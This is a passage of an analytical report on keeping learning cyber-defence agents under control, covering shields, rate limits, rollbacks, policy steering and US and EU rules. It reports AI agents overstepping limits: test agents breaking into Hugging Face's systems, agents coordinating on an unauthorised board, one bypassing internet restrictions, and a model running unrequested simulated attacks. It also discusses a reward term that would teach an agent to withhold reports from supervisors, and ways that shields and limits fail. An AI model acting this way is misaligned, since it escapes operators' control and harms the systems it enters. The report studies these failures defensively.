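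Losing the link therefore removes the human operator from exactly the cases that the earlier stages could not settle, and an enemy can cause this by jamming. Even with a good link, the operator sees only the cases that the automated stages failed to resolve. If the online model proposes a wrong action with high confidence and the arbiter accepts it, the operator is not consulted, and the result goes back into the online model as experience. The arbiter's criteria for accepting an action are therefore important, but Blakely and Théron leave them to further research.

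Another group at the workshop linked the agent's freedom to the state of communications. Some of its actions would be reflexes that an operator cannot override. Others would have a default that the operator knows beforehand and can override when there is a link. For a third kind, the agent would have no default and would have to wait for outside information. Waiting partly addresses Kott and Stump's problem. If wiping a server always needs a person's approval, the agent won't wipe it while the link is broken. However, an intruder who cuts the link also prevents the response.

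Asking for help only works if the agent asks at the right moments. The workshop report includes a deliberately simple example agent, AGENTX, which manages decoy servers and can call for help. Part of its reward is:

c · (justified calls) / (false calls)

Here c is the weight of this part of the reward. If there are ten attacks, an agent that calls for help in all ten cases, and five times without reason, earns 2c. An agent that calls for help in only three cases, and once without reason, earns 3c, although it did not report the other seven attacks. With no false calls, the formula divides by zero. AGENTX was meant as an illustration, to be tuned by its developers, but this part of the reward would teach an agent to leave its supervisors uninformed.

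### Limits that work without understanding the agent

The workshop judged an agent's risk by its impact (the harm it could cause) and its reach (how far that harm could spread), and recommended giving the agent no more reach than its mission needs. Operators can enforce this limit without knowing anything about the agent's representation or policy.

The most basic limit is the set of permissions on the agent's account. If the account has no right to shut down the payroll server, the operating system refuses the command, whatever the agent has learned since its last test. For very dangerous functions, the workshop report suggests physical separation, so that even a rogue agent cannot reach them. But permissions are often broader than operators would like. An agent that reinstalls computers, for example, needs administrator rights on them, and those rights allow many other actions. One remedy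 is a small separate service that holds the rights and accepts only a short list of requests from the agent.

Operators can also prefer actions they can undo. The agent can quarantine a suspicious file instead of deleting it, or copy a disk before restoring the machine. A block on network traffic can expire after an hour unless a person renews it. Reversible actions can still do harm while they last, for example by taking a hospital's records offline for an hour. An intruder who knows when a block expires can also wait until then.

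A rate limit caps how much the agent can do before anyone notices a mistake. If the agent may isolate six machines an hour and an operator needs two hours to respond, a faulty agent can wrongly isolate at most 12. On a vehicle without a link, the operator might not respond for days, so the agent also needs a limit on its total actions until someone renews its allowance. A fast-spreading worm could infect far more than six machines an hour, and an opponent could use up the allowance with false alarms before attacking.

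Limits on single agents do not necessarily protect a network of many agents. The workshop report describes hypothetical gateways that each learn to slow traffic when one source suddenly sends a lot. Each gateway behaves sensibly on its own, but in an emergency they might all slow traffic at once, when people most need the network. Operators therefore also have to limit the combined effect, for example by setting a minimum share of machines that must stay reachable.

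According to the workshop report, researchers disagree about how early such limits should apply. Some want them from the start, while others would first let the agent learn freely in simulation, because it may find solutions that people would have ruled out. The report treats restriction as the first design decision, but the two views are compatible if the limits are in place before the agent gets access to a working network.

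### One action through a shield

A shield is a separate program that checks the agent's actions against fixed rules. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2018) place it either before the agent, where it removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or after the agent, where it replaces a chosen action only if that action would break a rule. They compute the shield from an exact specification and a simplified model of the environment, so it can also stop an action that is harmless now but would make a later violation unavoidable.

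Suppose a company has two login servers, A and B, and a rule that employees must always be able to reach at least one. B is down for maintenance when an alert appears on A. The agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to isolating A, 0.3 to analysing it and 0.1 to doing nothing.

1. The agent draws an action and gets "isolate A".
2. The shield consults its own record of the network, which shows that B is unavailable. Isolating A would break the rule, so the shield stops the command.
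3. The shield removes this option. The other probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, become 0.75 for analysing A and 0.25 for doing nothing. The new draw gives "analyse A", which the shield allows.
4. The shield logs the blocked command, alerts an operator and tells the agent which action it carried out.

The last step is essential if the agent is still learning, because otherwise it would attribute the results of the analysis to the isolation that never happened. Alshiekh and colleagues consider penalising the blocked action, which teaches the agent to avoid it. If the agent instead receives the reward for the replacement action, it may keep proposing the blocked one, and its developers can never safely remove the shield.

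A shield suits a changing agent because its guarantee does not depend on the agent's weights. The shield blocks the same command from every version of the agent, including a poisoned one, whereas a proof about the agent itself applies only to the versions it covers. But the guarantee holds only if the shield's record and model are correct. If the record wrongly shows B as running, the shield will let the agent cut off the last login server.

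Many of the agent's mistakes break no rule, so the shield does not stop them. If the agent ignores an intruder, it takes no action for the shield to block, and a rule against ignoring intruders would require the shield to identify hostile activity. The shield would also let the agent isolate a healthy laptop after a false alarm. The rules can also help an attacker. In the example, the intruder is on server A, the one machine the agent may not isolate, and is safe there until an operator reads the alert.

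A backup controller takes over completely when the learned agent becomes unreliable. Under the principle Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a complicated controller runs the system as long as a simple, well-tested one could still bring it back to safety. Engineers can often calculate when an aircraft would pass beyond recovery, but they can't do this for data theft, because no controller can bring back stolen data. A simple backup can also be unsafe. On Nyberg and colleagues' cyber range, the simple rule that responded to every alert did more harm than having no defence, so the better backup there would have been to stop all disruptive actions and keep recording.

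### Steering a frozen agent

Operators may also want to change an agent's priorities during an attack, for example to protect customer data even if other services suffer. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, an October 2026 study, tested a way to do this without retraining. They extended CAGE 2 to networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts and added authentication, database and web servers that the usual reward ignores. They then combined a frozen policy, trained on the usual reward, with a second policy that favours actions protecting the chosen servers:

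π(a | o) = (1 − α) · π_trained(a | o) + α · π_priority(a | o)

Here a is an action and o is the current observation. The second policy needs no training because it scores each action with a hand-written formula. The operator sets α between 0 and 1. If the trained policy restores the database server with a probability of 2% and the second policy does so with a probability of 40%, α = 0.5 gives a combined probability of 21%. In the adaptive version, α is 0 until the agent observes that one of the chosen servers has been compromised, and 1 for as long as the compromise lasts.

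The researchers compared steering with the usual alternative, which is to give the agent a bonus during training for protecting the chosen servers. The table shows results for availability, the priority that covers all three kinds of server, against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for those servers. "Damage" is a weighted measure of harm to these servers, and "points lost" is the usual CAGE 2 score, which doesn't count that harm. Lower is better for both. Games on the larger network lasted 500 steps instead of 200.

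| Defender | Damage, 16 hosts | Points lost, 16 hosts | Damage, 61 hosts | Points lost, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only monitors | 0.61 | 3,199 | 0.63 | 9,248 |
| Trained on the usual reward | 0.61 | 588 | 0.61 | 2,358 |
| Trained with a large bonus | 0.01 | 1,146 | 0.61 | 2,938 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 0.15 | 1,947 | 0.14 | 17,833 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 0.09 | 5,492 | 0.08 | 47,764 |
| Steered, adaptive | 0.08 | 1,842 | 0.08 | 17,074 |

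On the small network, the training bonus did better than steering on both measures, but on the largest it had no effect on the damage. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that, with so many more states and actions, the agent received the bonus too rarely to learn from it. Steering still protected the servers, but at 61 hosts even the adaptive version lost nearly twice as many points as a defender that only watched. The paper calls adaptive steering balanced and practical, which is hard to accept for a network of that size.

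Adaptive steering did better in other cases. Against an attacker that headed directly for the same servers on the 61-host network, it cut the damage from 0.69 to 0.14, while the points lost rose only from 1,015 to 1,318. When the attacker left the chosen servers alone, adaptive steering added almost nothing to the points lost.

Whether the training bonus failed also depends on the measure. When the priority was confidentiality, only 6% of the bonus-trained agent's actions at 61 hosts counted as aligned with it, against 52% for adaptive steering. But damage was similar, at 0.35 for the bonus-trained agent and 0.32 for adaptive steering, and the bonus-trained agent lost slightly fewer points. The alignment score counts how often an agent chooses approved actions, which is a poor measure of how much harm it prevents.

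The adaptive rule reacts one step late because the agent must first observe that a server has been compromised. An attacker who stays hidden never triggers it, and an attacker who understands the rule could target a single server to draw the defender away from everything else. The experiments did not test this because all the attackers followed scripts. The researchers also trained a separate policy for each network size, so the study does not show that one frozen policy can cope with a growing network.

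Steering is useful because it takes effect within one step and an operator can reverse it just as fast. It can't replace a shield, because it only changes the probabilities of actions. With α = 0.5, a harmful action that has a 10% probability under the trained policy still has at least a 5% probability after steering.

### Controlling the learning itself

Developers can keep an agent fixed while it is in use and train a copy of it instead. The agent in use records data from its operation, and the developers check where that data came from before training the copy on it. They test the copy against old attacks and new attackers, and check that it follows the rules it was given. They then run it beside the current version without letting it act. If the copy does well, they give it control of a few machines, then more, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

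The early stages of a rollout have to include enough computers to reveal problems. Suppose the old version wrongly isolates a given laptop on 0.2% of days and the new one on 1%. If the new version runs on ten laptops for a week, there is about a 50% chance that it won't wrongly isolate any of them. With 200 laptops, the developers should expect about 14 wrong isolations in a week, compared with about three from the old version. A small trial mostly reveals obvious failures, such as an agent that isolates everything.

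Going back to an earlier version, called a rollback, requires more than a copy of the weights, because the agent's behaviour also depends on its notes, its input format and the settings of its shield. Developers should keep several old versions, since poisoned data may have entered long before anyone noticed. A rollback also brings back old weaknesses. An opponent who knows how to beat version 7 could try to make version 8 look faulty so that the operators reinstall version 7.

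Freezing an agent between releases lets people know what they are running. Tests and proofs apply to the version in use, investigators can rerun its decisions after an incident, and hostile data has to pass a check before it affects behaviour. An agent that learns live loses most of these benefits but can adapt sooner. If the full release procedure takes ten days, a live learner could respond to a new attack ten days earlier.

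Freezing a system is risky because its performance can decline over time, as it did for Haque and colleagues' malware detectors, and because attackers such as *Trident*'s can learn to exploit it. But continued learning does not reliably fix this. Herzog and colleagues retrained their detectors monthly, and performance still declined on the most realistic dataset. No study seems to compare a live learner with staged updates on a working network.

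On present evidence, staged updates are the better choice for an office or a hospital with reliable links. If an attack is urgent, the operators can add a rule to the shield the same day. The case for learning alone is stronger for a vehicle that is cut off for weeks, but its developers are least able to notice if the learning goes wrong. The developers could allow changes only in a small module or within preset limits, and have the agent return to its original weights if a built-in test fails.

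### Frozen weights and changing behaviour

Incidents in 2026 showed that AI agents can depart from their developers' plans without any change to their weights. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

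Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed during such a test, and METR describes the agents coordinating through messages and files. The agents therefore appear to have adapted through their context, each acting on what others had written. Freezing the weights would not have prevented this, but a working barrier between the agents might have.

In September, an agent got past a restriction on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The agent was being trained, so its weights were changing, but that does not show the changes caused the behaviour.

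The UK's AI Security Institute also tested whether models stay within an assigned task, but in a simulation. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards switched off, completed an unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model did so in 6.3%.

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After the September incident, OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models. A developer can do this because the agents run on computers it controls. Nobody could pause a defensive agent on a vehicle that has lost its communications link, so the agent would have to stop itself after a set time without contact.

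All these agents were large language models, and those in the July attack had been set to attack, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a small defender such as KEEP would misbehave. They are better evidence about the limits, since an instruction, a test plan and a barrier that the agents could get around all failed to keep them within bounds.

### What the rules require

The main US rules on military autonomy are in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The directive requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons against opponents who adapt, and clear procedures for switching functions off. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must end it or ask an operator. The armed services must retest a weapon after changes and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for more tests.

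Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons, once before development and again before use. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The main text sets no numerical threshold for this. A system that learned a little every day might stay within its approval after each step and still end up far from the version that officials reviewed.

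None of this applies directly to the agents discussed here, because the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", whether they defend networks or attack them. If a defender could alter a weapon's software, the weapon's reviewers would presumably have to consider that, but the directive would not require separate approval for the defender.

The directive may soon change. The department issued it in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its latest update to January 2023. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule. The update was still pending in July, when the law and policy journal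 Just Security discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. There appears to be no public report of its release by early October, so the 2023 version is the latest one known.

In a letter, US senator Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He warned that a foreign opponent might deliberately cause accidents by manipulating systems the military had introduced hastily. Annual reviews should help the rules keep up with the technology, but a learning agent could change many times between reviews, so the requirement to retest after changes matters more.

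A separate US rule is more relevant to agents that rewrite their own code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security, and development teams must record which models, versions and important datasets they used. If the Pentagon developed a defender that edited its own program, this rule would probably apply. It is less clear whether the approval requirement would cover ordinary learning, which changes the agent's weights rather than program code in the usual sense.

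Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes on sale or into use, and again after a substantial modification. Changes through learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. A provider could declare, for example, that an alarm threshold may move between 0.6 and 0.8 while the list of permitted actions stays the same. Describing the possible changes in advance would be much harder for an agent that could change its own architecture.

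If a high-risk system keeps learning, the Act also requires its provider to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's biased outputs become its later training data. Providers must guard against poisoned data and design the system so that a person can oversee and stop it.

These duties will probably apply to few network-defence agents. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but according to the Act's introductory part, components intended solely for cybersecurity do not count as such. An agent defending a hospital's network would therefore probably not be high-risk, even if it could take patient records offline.

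An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 also changed the dates for the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products that already have their own safety rules.
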